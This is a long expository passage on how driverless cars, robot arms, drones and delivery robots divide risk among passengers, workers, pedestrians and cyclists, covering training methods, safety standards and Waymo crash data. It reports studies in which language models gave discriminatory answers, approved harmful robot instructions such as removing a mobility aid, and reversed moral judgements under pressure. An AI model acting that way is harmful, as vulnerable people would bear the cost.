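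A firm answer can still depend on things that should not matter. In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024), models' preferences changed with the language of the question. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, found that 23 vision-language models reversed an average of 40 per cent of their moral judgements when the researchers added misleading text, pressure or symbols that left the moral facts unchanged. A car cannot refuse to choose a path, but some models don't answer at all. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models frequently refused Moral Machine dilemmas in initial tests.

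### Training a driver under a limit on risk

A developer who wants a particular division of risk can build it into the training. The simplest way is to subtract points for risk as well as for collisions, but the developer then has to guess how many points to subtract for each unit of risk. If the penalty is too small, the policy drives dangerously, and if it is too large, the car may hardly move.

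Li and Okhrin's algorithm, EthicAR, sets a limit on risk instead and lets the training find the penalty. At each step in the simulator, the policy chooses a sideways position, a speed and a time of up to two seconds in which to reach them. Ordinary control software turns these choices into a smooth path. A second calculation works out the risk to everyone involved and combines it into a cost, using the Munich planner's terms for average risk, equality and worst harm. Training then solves

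$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\lambda \geq 0} \; \left[ J(\pi) - \lambda \left( D(\pi) - \eta \right) \right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $J$ is its expected number of points, $D$ is its expected total cost over a drive and $\eta$ is the limit on that cost. The penalty $\lambda$ rises while the cost is over the limit and falls once it is below. If the limit is 0.6 and the policy's cost is 0.9, each round of training penalizes risk more heavily, until driving more cautiously earns more points than driving fast.

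Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so a policy can train for a long time and learn almost nothing about them. EthicAR stores past moments and replays them during training. It replays a moment more often if the network's forecast of points or cost was badly wrong, so the rare dangerous ones come up often. The network also has a memory of the last few time steps, which helps it predict what other road users will do. Without the memory or the selective replay, the policy exceeded the limit.

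Li and Okhrin trained the policies on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded by Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, and tested them on 75 others. They compared policies that considered only the car's own risk with policies that considered everyone's. The last column, calculated from their averages, divides other people's risk by the car's:

| Training | Limit | Risk to the car | Risk to others | Ratio |
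|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | None | 0.082 | 0.398 | 4.9 |
| Penalty for own risk | None | 0.040 | 0.164 | 4.1 |
| Penalty for everyone's risk | None | 0.045 | 0.158 | 3.5 |
| EthicAR, own risk | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 | 4.8 |
| | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 | 3.6 |
| | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 | 2.4 |
| EthicAR, everyone's risk | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 | 3.2 |
| | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 | 2.8 |
| | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 | 2.4 |

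With the strictest limit on everyone's risk, the risk to others was 82 per cent lower than with points alone. As in the Munich simulations, most of the improvement came from considering risk at all, and a simple penalty for the car's own risk achieved nearly three-quarters of it. At the strictest limit, considering everyone's risk made both the car and others safer than considering only the car's, but the ratio between their risks stayed the same. The results varied so much between scenarios (0.071 has a standard deviation of 0.074) that the order of the lower rows is uncertain.

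In one scenario, the car follows a cyclist on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic. The policy trained on points alone tries to overtake and leaves the cyclist very little room, while EthicAR stays behind the cyclist.

Li and Okhrin argue that care for others also protects the car's passengers, because at limits of 0.6 and 0.75 the policy that considered everyone exposed the car to less risk than the selfish policy did. But the difference may come from how the limits work. The cost for everyone's risk includes terms that the selfish cost leaves out, so a limit of 0.6 is probably stricter for the first policy than for the second, and training doesn't reward either policy for reducing its cost further once it is under the limit. At a limit of 1.0, the selfish policy was safer for the car. A fairer comparison would adjust the limits until both policies made equally fast progress.

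These are calculated risks, not injuries, and the researchers assumed during training that the car detects everybody perfectly. To calculate the risk to pedestrians and cyclists, they also used the paths these people actually took, with some random error added. A car on the road can't know those paths in advance, so it would probably do worse.

### A limit for each person

EthicAR's limit applies to a combined cost, so a policy can satisfy it while one group remains in much more danger than the others. A developer could instead set separate limits for the passengers, for people in other vehicles and for people on foot or on bicycles, each with its own penalty:

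$$J(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k \left( D_k(\pi) - \eta_k \right)$$

If the cyclists' risk were over its limit, only the cyclists' penalty would rise, and extra safety for the passengers could not make up for it. A high final penalty for cyclists would mean that the policy could earn many more points if it were allowed to endanger them slightly more, so the penalty would indicate how much speed and progress the policy gives up to protect them.

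Even separate limits would only hold on average over many drives. A policy could stay within the cyclists' limit and still expose one cyclist to ten times the usual risk on one drive. To rule that out, the car has to check each path before driving it, as the Munich planner does with its ceiling. The two methods work well together, because a policy that has learned to stay within a limit will rarely produce a path that fails the check.

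### Ratings, styles and takeovers

A developer who cannot write down a good formula for risk can ask people which driving they prefer. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo dataset, contains 4,021 short recordings of situations that make up less than 0.03 per cent of normal driving. At chosen moments, expert raters scored each of three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. Developers can measure how closely a new policy's paths match the ones the raters liked.

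Raters give each path a single score that covers the cyclist's safety, the passenger's comfort and the car's progress. A path that gives the cyclist plenty of room but holds up traffic could get a 7, and so could a faster path that passes too close. A policy trained on these scores learns how the raters trade safety against progress, though none of them had to state it.

Many developers train on pairs of paths. In a popular method, direct preference optimisation, the network raises the probability of the preferred path and lowers that of the other by minimising

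$$L = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi(\text{preferred})}{\pi_0(\text{preferred})} - \log \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_0(\text{rejected})} \right] \right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy before this training, $\beta$ controls how far the new one may move away from it, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula contains nothing about who is at risk. All of that comes from whoever, or whatever, labels the pairs.

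In *VL-DPO* (2026), the labels come from a vision-language model. The tuned policy scored about 12 per cent higher on Waymo's ratings than the original policy and 4 per cent higher than one tuned only by imitation. In an example from the paper, the earlier policies drive conservatively, while the new one is more efficient and more human-like. This change may benefit everyone, or it may save the passenger time by putting a pedestrian at greater risk, and we can't tell which from the overall score. If the labelling model has biases like those in FairYield, the driving policy could also learn them, even though it never receives information about anyone's religion or gender.

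Some training deliberately gives priority to the person in the car. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which has several co-authors from the car maker Li Auto, tunes a policy towards an "aggressive" style. The policy proposes several paths for each scene and earns more reward the closer a path comes to what an aggressive human driver did there. The reward has no term for other people's risk, although a later filter removes unsuitable paths. *Drive My Way* (2026) fits the policy to individual drivers' preferences. This is a learned version of Himmelreich's proposal to let passengers set driving parameters, and it has the same weakness, because the system has no preference profile for cyclists.

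Feedback from real trips is skewed in a similar way. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) trains a policy on cases where a human driver took over from the software, and treats the six seconds before each takeover as bad driving. This is a sensible way to learn from mistakes the driver noticed. But a cyclist frightened by a close pass cannot take over the car, so if the driver stays calm, the pass may count as normal driving.

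Developers could correct some of this by choosing better pairs. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that their success depends heavily on how informative the pairs are and how well they reflect real preferences. If two paths took equally long but left a cyclist different amounts of room, raters would have to choose between the cyclist and the passenger. Some raters should be people who cycle or use a wheelchair in traffic, and they should see the pass from outside the car as well as from the driver's seat.

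### Removing traits from the input

Yoldas and colleagues suggest removing demographic details before a model makes its decision. Their results give this some support, since on average the models stopped more often when the text didn't describe the pedestrian's traits. Mistral was an exception and stopped less often when the text left out gender. Demographic details can also get into the text without anyone asking for them. When the researchers asked a vision-language model to describe the street scenes, it mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times, although they had told it not to use other words for pedestrians.

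Filtering text is fairly easy, but a policy that works directly from camera images receives a person's skin tone and clothing in the same pixels that show where the person is. Some traits also matter for safety. An elderly pedestrian may need longer to cross, and a blind one may not see that the car is still moving. A better filter would replace a label like "elderly" with the information the car needs, such as a walking speed of 0.8 metres per second, and leave out religion and ethnicity.

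Other information can act as a proxy for the traits that a filter removes. If human drivers stop less often in a neighbourhood where most pedestrians are Black, a policy trained on their driving, with access to a map, could learn to stop less often there too, even without any information about the person at the kerb.

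## Contact limits for robots and ground-risk estimates for drones

A factory robot arm usually has no information about the age, sex or health of the person working beside it. It uses the same force limits for everyone, although the same knock can hurt one person and not another.

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, allows a robot arm to touch a worker as long as the force and pressure stay below a limit for that part of the body. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot installations, adopts these limits unchanged, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026).

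### From a volunteer's pain to a robot's speed

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the arm and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The force peaks when the spring is most compressed, so the highest safe speed is

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}} \sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}}$$

Here $F_{\max}$ is the force limit, $k$ the stiffness of the flesh, $m_R$ the effective mass of the robot at the point of contact and $m_H$ that of the body part. The specification gives a forearm an effective mass of 2 kg, because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. With an illustrative robot mass of 10 kg, a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 320 newtons, the robot may move at up to 1.24 metres per second.

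If the forearm is trapped against a bench, it cannot recoil, so the safe speed at the same force limit falls to 0.51 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification's collision formula doesn't cover this case. The specification only sets lower force limits for slow squeezing than for brief impacts.

A robot arm's safe speed is proportional to the force limit. Halving the limit would protect workers who are more sensitive to pain but also halve the arm's safe speed, so a committee that sets the limit is trading some workers' pain against the factory's output.

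### Who the volunteers were

Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy people until each reported pain. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, a summary by the German accident insurers who paid for the study, reports that the volunteers were aged 18 to 66 and included 57 men and 40 metalworkers. Men and metalworkers had higher pain thresholds, while age played only a minor role.

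Pain thresholds varied widely between people. At the tip of the index finger, the median volunteer felt pain at 58 newtons, but a tenth felt it at 35 or less and another tenth only at 102 or more. If the rest of the formula stayed the same, a robot would have to move about a third as fast to avoid hurting someone with a threshold of 35 newtons as it would for someone with a threshold of 102.

Each limit in the specification is meant to be the third quartile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, according to Behrens and Pliske (2019) in *Human-Robot Collaboration*. About three-quarters of the volunteers therefore felt pain at or below the limit. This appears to conflict with the specification's own rule, which *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* summarises as no stress beyond the onset of pain. Women are probably overrepresented among the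 people whom a permitted contact would hurt, though the pain would be slight. The Mainz team recorded 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements.

Behrens and Pliske describe three further studies, which the Fraunhofer IFF research institute ran between 2015 and 2019. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so they would not tense up before contact. In the impact tests, a weighted pendulum struck them a little faster each time until they said "stop". The researchers did not test the neck muscles because a blow there could make a person lose consciousness. They estimated that limit from the jaw instead.

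To check the Mainz results, they also repeated its pressure tests on 11 people with the same type of device. These are some of the limits that each set of measurements would give, in newtons per square centimetre:

| Body part | Mainz | Fraunhofer |
|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 |
| Jaw muscle | 110 | 30 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 40 |
| Forearm muscle | 190 | 60 |
| Palm of the dominant hand | 260 | 70 |
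| Shin | 220 | 210 |

The two teams' force measurements agreed much better, so part of the gap may come from how they measured or analysed peak pressure. Eleven people is also a small sample. Still, Behrens and Pliske reported that a South Korean study got similar results. They strongly recommended the lower limits for future standards, but the 2025 standard kept the old ones.

The limits for impacts raise a similar doubt. The specification allows at least twice as much force in a brief impact as in a slow squeeze. In the Fraunhofer data, this allowance was cautious for a fingertip, which tolerated 2.6 times as much, but too generous for the abdomen (1.3 times) and the thigh (1.4 times). *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, a test of 40 healthy Korean men, also found that pain began below the specification's limits, but it reached the most the men could bear only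 above them.

### Children, older people and people who are ill

None of these studies included children, and the Fraunhofer team turned away anyone past working age or with a relevant medical condition. DGUV warns that the Mainz results "cannot readily be transferred to sick people". This is a moderate problem in a factory, where most workers resemble the volunteers, but a serious one if a company uses the same numbers for a robot in a school, shop or care home.

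Putting a child's body mass into the formula would reduce the protection further, because a lighter arm recoils more easily and the formula therefore permits a higher speed. If the forearm's effective mass were 1 kg instead of 2 kg and nothing else changed, the permitted speed would rise from 1.24 to 1.68 metres per second. Setting a safe speed for children requires a force limit measured or estimated for children. Their height also matters, because a robot arm moving level with an adult's breastbone may be level with a child's face. In the Fraunhofer tests, the limit for a blunt impact was 110 newtons at the adult breastbone but 70 at the jaw.

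Pain may be the wrong measure for older or ill people. A force that a healthy volunteer found merely uncomfortable could cause a fracture in someone with fragile bones, and someone with nerve damage might feel nothing while a gripper injured their hand. The volunteer studies can't show how much lower the limits should be for either person.

### How drone operators estimate risk on the ground

A parcel drone endangers people who may not know it is overhead. In the European Union, operators of medium-risk flights can assess this risk with a method called SORA (specific operations risk assessment). The current version is in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), published by EASA, the EU's aviation regulator. SORA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours.

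The operator marks out the area in which the drone could fly or come down, finds the highest population density there, and uses it to look up a ground-risk class. For a drone up to 1 metre across with a top speed of 25 metres per second, the class is 2 if the density is below 5 people per square kilometre, and it rises by one with each tenfold increase in density. A higher class can require stronger evidence that the operator will keep control of the drone.

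The class drops by one if the drone is unlikely to break through a roof and most of the people underneath are indoors. This reduction does not apply over large outdoor gatherings, but a few people in their gardens or a person sleeping rough still count as part of a sheltered population.

Density also depends on the map's grid size. A house with four people in an otherwise empty square kilometre gives a density of 4 people per square kilometre on a one-kilometre grid and 100 on a 200-metre grid, as Cernan, Denele and Markert point out in *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*. For the small drone above, the finer grid moves the house from class 2 to class 4, although the danger to the people inside is the same. The three authors regard the higher class as inflated and propose an optional step that averages each square with its neighbours. The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, instead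 keeps the highest density in each square so that averaging doesn't hide small clusters of people.

### Two routes for one parcel

Blom and Jiang (2021), in *Safety risk posed to persons on the ground by commercial UAS-based services*, give a simple formula for the expected number of deaths per flight:

$$E = \rho \times s \times A \times P_F \times \lambda \times T$$

The ground-risk estimate is the product of the population density ($\rho$), the share of people without shelter ($s$), the area a crash would hit ($A$), the chance that an unprotected person in that area dies ($P_F$), the number of crashes per flight hour ($\lambda$) and the flight time ($T$).

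Suppose, with invented figures, that a small drone crashes once in 10,000 flight hours and hits an area of 10 square metres. One person in five is outdoors, and an unprotected person inside the area has a 50 per cent chance of dying. The drone can fly straight over a dense district or take a longer way round:

| | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre | 6,000 | 1,000 |
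| Flight time | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Expected deaths per billion flights | 60 | 15 |
| Expected deaths per million flight hours | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| SORA class, with the sheltering credit | 5 | 4 |

Both routes meet the target of one death per million hours. The detour is the obvious choice for a single flight because it cuts expected deaths by three-quarters.

### Many flights over the same people

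The answer is less obvious for a company that flies every day. Suppose the drone travels at 60 km/h and crashes scatter evenly over a strip 100 metres wide. One flight then poses the same risk to anyone outdoors under either route, about 8 in 100 billion. The detour has a lower total risk only because it passes over 900 people instead of 3,600.

If the company makes 20,000 flights a year to ten districts, it can use ten straight routes like the one above or send every flight along the same detour. Under the rule in the last column, nobody's yearly risk may exceed one in a million, so the company sends 12,000 flights along the detour and spreads the other 8,000 over the straight routes.

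| | Ten straight routes | One shared detour | Detour with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 0.0012 | 0.0003 | 0.00066 |
| Highest yearly risk to a person always outdoors | 0.17 in a million | 1.7 in a million | 1 in a million |

Sending every flight along the detour prevents the most deaths, but each person beneath it bears ten times the risk that anyone bore under the straight routes. Reducing total risk conflicts with sharing it equally among households, as it did between the passenger and the cyclist. The limit more than doubles expected deaths compared with the shared detour, though they remain well below those for the straight routes.

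*A Simulation Study of Risk-Aware Path Planning in Mitigating the Third-Party Risk* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in a simulated parcel service in Delft. Drones flew from one depot to 71 delivery points in an area with about 130,000 people. The route planner minimised a weighted sum of distance and population density along the path. Risk-aware routes could reduce total deaths compared with the shortest paths, but they caused what the paper calls a "critical increase" in risk for people living in the areas the planner favoured.

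Even straight routes concentrate risk around the depot, where they all meet. Blom and Jiang's model assumes an evenly spread population and straight flights in every direction. The yearly risk at distance $y$ from a depot with delivery radius $R$ is then proportional to $(R^2 - y^2)/y$. With a radius of 3 kilometres, someone living 300 metres from the depot faces about 12 times the risk of someone 2 kilometres away, even if both order the same number of parcels.

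A risk target per flight hour does not show how risk builds up when many drones fly over the same area. *Third Party Risk Indicators and Their Use in Safety Regulations* (Jiang, Blom and Sharpanskykh, 2020) examined the European and American methods of the time, including an older version of SORA, and found that none added up the risk from these repeated flights. SORA's 2025 target is still per flight hour. The Netherlands already limits the yearly risk at each populated location around airports and hazardous plants to one in a million, and a similar limit for drones would protect people under a popular route. A public body would have to add up the risk from all operators' flights, since three operators could each stay below the limit over the same street but together exceed it.

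### Delivery robots on the pavement

A pavement robot is slow and light, so it may endanger people more by where it forces them to go than by hitting them. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road in Pittsburgh when a Starship delivery robot, waiting to cross, blocked the kerb ramp she needed to leave the road. The robot was clear of the traffic while it waited, but it left her exposed to it. The University of Pittsburgh paused the trial after she complained. In September 2025 a video from West Hollywood showed a Serve Robotics robot and a man on a mobility scooter colliding after the robot stopped in his way.

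The public evidence of danger to blind pedestrians consists more of warnings than of recorded collisions. A robot may be too quiet to hear, and a person using a cane may find it only by hitting it. Toronto's accessibility committee warned of the danger to people with low vision or limited mobility before the city banned such robots from its pavements in 2021. *Accessibility and the Crowded Sidewalk* (Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues, 2021) uses interviews with officials, companies and disabled activists to describe how delivery robots and scooters add obstacles to pavements that were already hard to use.

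These cases show how the harm happens, but not how often. Comparing a wheelchair user's risk with other pedestrians' would require counts of both encounters and incidents. Counting only collisions would have missed what happened to Ackerman.

### Robots in the home

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and excludes consumer products. ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots first published in 2014, calls for designers to consider the physical condition of users and other people nearby. In principle, this includes frail people and children, but designers still need injury data for them, which the volunteer studies do not provide.

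Humanoid robots can also fall on people. An industrial arm can usually stop safely when its power is cut, whereas a robot that balances on two legs may topple. If a 60-kg robot's centre of mass drops by 0.9 metres, it releases about 530 joules, roughly 70 times the energy of the 10-kg arm moving at 1.24 metres per second. An adult might step aside, but a toddler or someone in bed could not. ISO has been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to keep their balance.

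A home robot could also do harm by following a bad instruction. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Hundt, Azeem and colleagues asked several widely used language models how a robot should treat people with various personal traits, in tasks that included deciding whom to rescue and how close to approach. Some answers were openly discriminatory. For example, models labelled "mute" people, but not "able-bodied" people, as untrustworthy.

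The researchers also asked the models whether a robot should carry out harmful instructions, and every model accepted at least one. Models approved taking a mobility aid away from its user. A force limit would not prevent that, because a robot can pick up a cane without touching anyone.

The models gave these answers in text, without controlling a robot, and newer ones may refuse more often. In an earlier experiment, *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022), Hundt and colleagues tested a simulated robot that used a model to match images to words. The robot had to put blocks with people's faces on them into a box. When told to pack "the criminal", it chose Black men's faces more often than white men's, although a photograph of a face can't show whether someone is a criminal.

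## Crash records and incidents from driverless fleets

Driverless taxis have now covered enough miles for researchers to count the people they injure by broad type of road user. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its competitors publish little or nothing about their mileage. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

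### Injuries by type of road user

Waymo counts its injury crashes from the reports that American operators must send to NHTSA. It then estimates how many injury crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The estimate starts from police records and traffic counts in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises this figure because, by a federal estimate, 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

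| Type of injury crash | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |
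| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37–73% |

Waymo's page gives no uncertainty intervals by type of victim, so those in the last column are calculated from the counts. The calculation treats the estimates for human drivers as exact, so the true uncertainty is wider. Even so, the reductions for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are far too large to be chance. They are also close to the 92, 82 and 82 per cent that Waymo reported after 56.7 million miles.

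Vulnerable road users also make up a smaller share of the injury crashes, at 24 of Waymo's roughly 180, or about 13 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the human estimate. At this level of detail, Waymo's figures do not show the shift in danger towards them that Hölzer warned about. Rear-end crashes have improved least, making up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and about a sixth of those in the human estimate.

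### Riders and people in other cars

It is much harder to compare injuries among Waymo's riders with injuries among people in other vehicles. The federal reports give only the worst injury in each crash, not how many people were hurt, and Waymo's published totals do not separate the two groups.

Airbag deployments offer a rough substitute. Airbags deployed in the Waymo itself 0.05 times per million miles, compared with 1.06 for human-driven cars, a rate 95 per cent lower. Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle occurred 0.29 times per million miles, compared with 1.61. Subtracting the first pair of rates from the second gives the rate of crashes in which airbags deployed only in another vehicle, which was 0.24 for Waymo and 0.55 for human-driven cars, or about 56 per cent lower. People in other vehicles benefited, but those inside the Waymo seem to have benefited more.

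Part of that difference is mechanical. In a rear-end collision, the following car's front airbags are more likely to deploy than the lead car's, and Waymo's cars are usually in front. A Waymo rider with whiplash would not appear in the airbag figures.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used federal reports from all American operators to study rear-end crashes that involved an injury, a tow or a deployed airbag. Driverless cars ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one.

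Sudden braking could produce this pattern. A car that stops sharply whenever a pedestrian might step out transfers risk from the pedestrian to the driver behind. Jang looked for signs of sudden braking and found that driverless cars were not unusually likely to be stationary when hit from behind. This doesn't rule out sudden braking, because a car that has just braked hard may still be moving when the next one hits it.

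*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study by IIHS researchers, provides better evidence. Per mile, other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than human-driven ones. The uncertainty interval just includes no difference, but if Waymo's braking were a serious danger to the people behind, its cars should have been rear-ended more often than human-driven ones.

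Some of that danger could go uncounted, because Waymo's comparison covers only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. In August 2026 an empty Waymo stopped suddenly in a Denver street and three human-driven vehicles crashed behind it, according to a CBS report cited in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026). Police did not blame the Waymo, and cited one of the drivers for following too closely. If none of the three vehicles touched the Waymo, a crash like this would not appear in Waymo's injury figures. The human figures have the same gap, so the comparison is fair only if human drivers cause such pile-ups about as often as Waymos do.

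### Empty cars

In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). An empty car has no one inside to hurt, so these miles lower the injury figures without any improvement in the driving.

Jang estimated how much empty cars lower the share of driverless crashes that cause injury. Among the more serious crashes, somebody was hurt in 66 per cent of those involving human drivers and 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars. Excluding empty cars raises the driverless figure to 44 per cent, so they account for about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which an airbag deploys have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

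For pedestrians, the effect is the opposite. An empty car can hit them as hard as a full one, so they bear risk even when nobody is getting a ride. If half of Waymo's miles everywhere were empty, and we divided all seven pedestrian injury crashes by the occupied miles alone, the rate would double but still be about 85 per cent below the human estimate.

### Objections to the human benchmark

The reduction in crashes depends on what Waymo is compared with. Teoh and colleagues read the operators' descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, which avoided having to estimate how many crashes people fail to report. About a quarter of the incidents were not crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. Of the remaining 736, only 159 would have led to a call to the police by this standard, and 64 of those involved driverless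 Waymos. Over about 50 million miles, the driverless Waymos had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers, with an interval from 60 to 75 per cent, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

The independent study therefore supports the overall claim. For vulnerable road users it has little to say, because it found so few of them:

| Collisions with | Waymo | Rate compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
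|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Cyclists | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| Motorcyclists | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06–2.81 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Waymo's cars did slightly worse than human drivers with cyclists here, although Waymo reported 82 per cent fewer cyclist injuries over nearly the same miles. The two studies count different things, since a reportable collision may not injure anyone. They also use different benchmarks. The IIHS benchmark for San Francisco covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo did not drive, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets it uses.

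That choice greatly changes the human benchmark. Waymo puts the human rate in San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Correcting the second figure for unreported crashes would raise it only to about 1.9. Waymo's weighting is reasonable in principle, because dense streets have more crashes, but its benchmark is more than three times the corrected figure and should be checked independently. Against the lower benchmark, Waymo's injury crash rate in the city was still 76 per cent below that of human drivers. Its rate for all reportable crashes was only 35 per cent lower, a smaller gap that Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests may reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes are reportable.

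The correction for unreported crashes matters less. Without it, the estimate for pedestrians would fall from 93 to about 63, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 93 to 89 per cent. For motorcyclists, the reduction would fall from 82 to about 73 per cent.

Another complaint is that average human driving is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and old cars with poor brakes. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average does not make a fleet safe. Waymo says it would like to compare its cars with sober drivers as well, but nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. Both comparisons are legitimate. A cyclist deciding whether to welcome driverless taxis should care about the drivers they would replace, including drunk ones. An engineer deciding whether a collision was avoidable should probably compare the car with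 an attentive driver.

Deaths are too rare for either comparison. The human rate in the IIHS study implies about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, so even if a fleet halved that rate, its lower total could easily look like chance.

The operators also write the descriptions that outside researchers have to rely on. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read them and work out which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. The model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of these, although its instructions were to go by the point of contact and ignore the wording. Human readers may be less influenced by the wording, but they work from the same descriptions.

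Waymo's results do not carry over to other companies. IIHS points out in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that without mileage figures, nobody can tell how often the other fleets crash. Its president, David Harkey, concludes that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

### What the records leave out about the people struck

No public dataset on driverless fleets appears to record a struck person's age, disability or skin tone in a form that anyone can count. Researchers would need such data to learn whether a fleet endangers some pedestrians more than others. The federal reports have coded fields for the type of road user, the worst injury and whether all passengers wore seat belts, but "pedestrian" covers a six-year-old, a blind man and a jogger. The reports' written descriptions may mention a child, though companies can redact them,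 and some have redacted an entire description.

Records of ordinary crashes contain more about the people involved. The federal database of fatal crashes lists the age, sex and race of people who died, and has codes for pedestrians who were blind or used a wheelchair. Police reports usually give an age. Waymo already requests police reports to check which of its crashes caused serious injuries. It also publishes the dates and locations of its crashes, so a researcher could request the same reports and add the victims' ages. Skin tone would still be missing, because the race a police officer records is a poor guide to how a person appears to a camera.

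Calculating how often driverless cars hit people in each group requires knowing how often the cars encounter that group. If 10 per cent of the injured were children, that would be alarming if children made up 2 per cent of the pedestrians a fleet encounters, but reassuring if they made up 20 per cent. The cars' cameras record these encounters, but the companies do not publish counts.

### How many collisions a fair test needs

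Suppose those gaps were filled, and that one group makes up 10 per cent of encounters and is twice as likely as everyone else to be hit. Its share of the collisions would be

$$\frac{0.1 \times 2}{0.1 \times 2 + 0.9} = 18.2\%$$

The test has to tell whether the group makes up 10 per cent of victims, as expected if the risk were equal, or 18.2 per cent, as expected if its risk were double. With 110 collisions, those shares come to 11 and 20 victims. A result of 17 or more would count as significant, because equal risk would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time. The test would detect a doubled risk about 80 per cent of the time. A test that also allowed for the group being safer than average would need between 125 and 140 collisions, depending on the method.

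Waymo's total is seven collisions. With so few, the same test would detect a higher risk only if at least three of the victims came from the group, and it would miss a doubled risk 88 times out of 100. Even if the group's risk were doubled, there would be a one-in-four chance that none of the victims belonged to it. At the present rate, the fleet would have to drive about 4.3 billion miles to reach 110 collisions, nearly 16 times as far as it has gone. For a group that makes up 1 per cent of encounters, which may be too high a figure for wheelchair users, the test would require more than 800 collisions.

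The data are scarce partly because Waymo's cars injured only seven pedestrians. Human drivers would have injured about 93 over the same distance, almost enough for the test. With so few injuries, a very good average can coexist with a poor result for a few people. If the 10 per cent group accounted for a tenth of the human estimate, or 9.3 injuries, and all seven of Waymo's victims came from it, the group would be only 25 per cent safer than with human drivers. Everybody else would be 100 per cent safer, and the published figure would still be 93 per cent. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the total is consistent with it, and the image benchmarks, in which detectors missed children far more often than adults, are a reason to check.

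Researchers could get an answer sooner by pooling records from several fleets, but only if the records are comparable. They could also get one sooner by studying events that are more common than injuries, such as hard braking and failures to yield.

### Uber and Cruise

Until then, much of the argument rests on individual cases. If investigators can read a car's logs, they can use one case to prove that a particular design flaw contributed to an injury. They can't use it to show how often the flaw matters, or that one group faces a higher risk than another, because they have nothing to compare it with.

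In March 2018, an Uber test car travelling at 63 km/h hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. She was about 110 metres away at that point, nearly three times the distance the car needed to stop.

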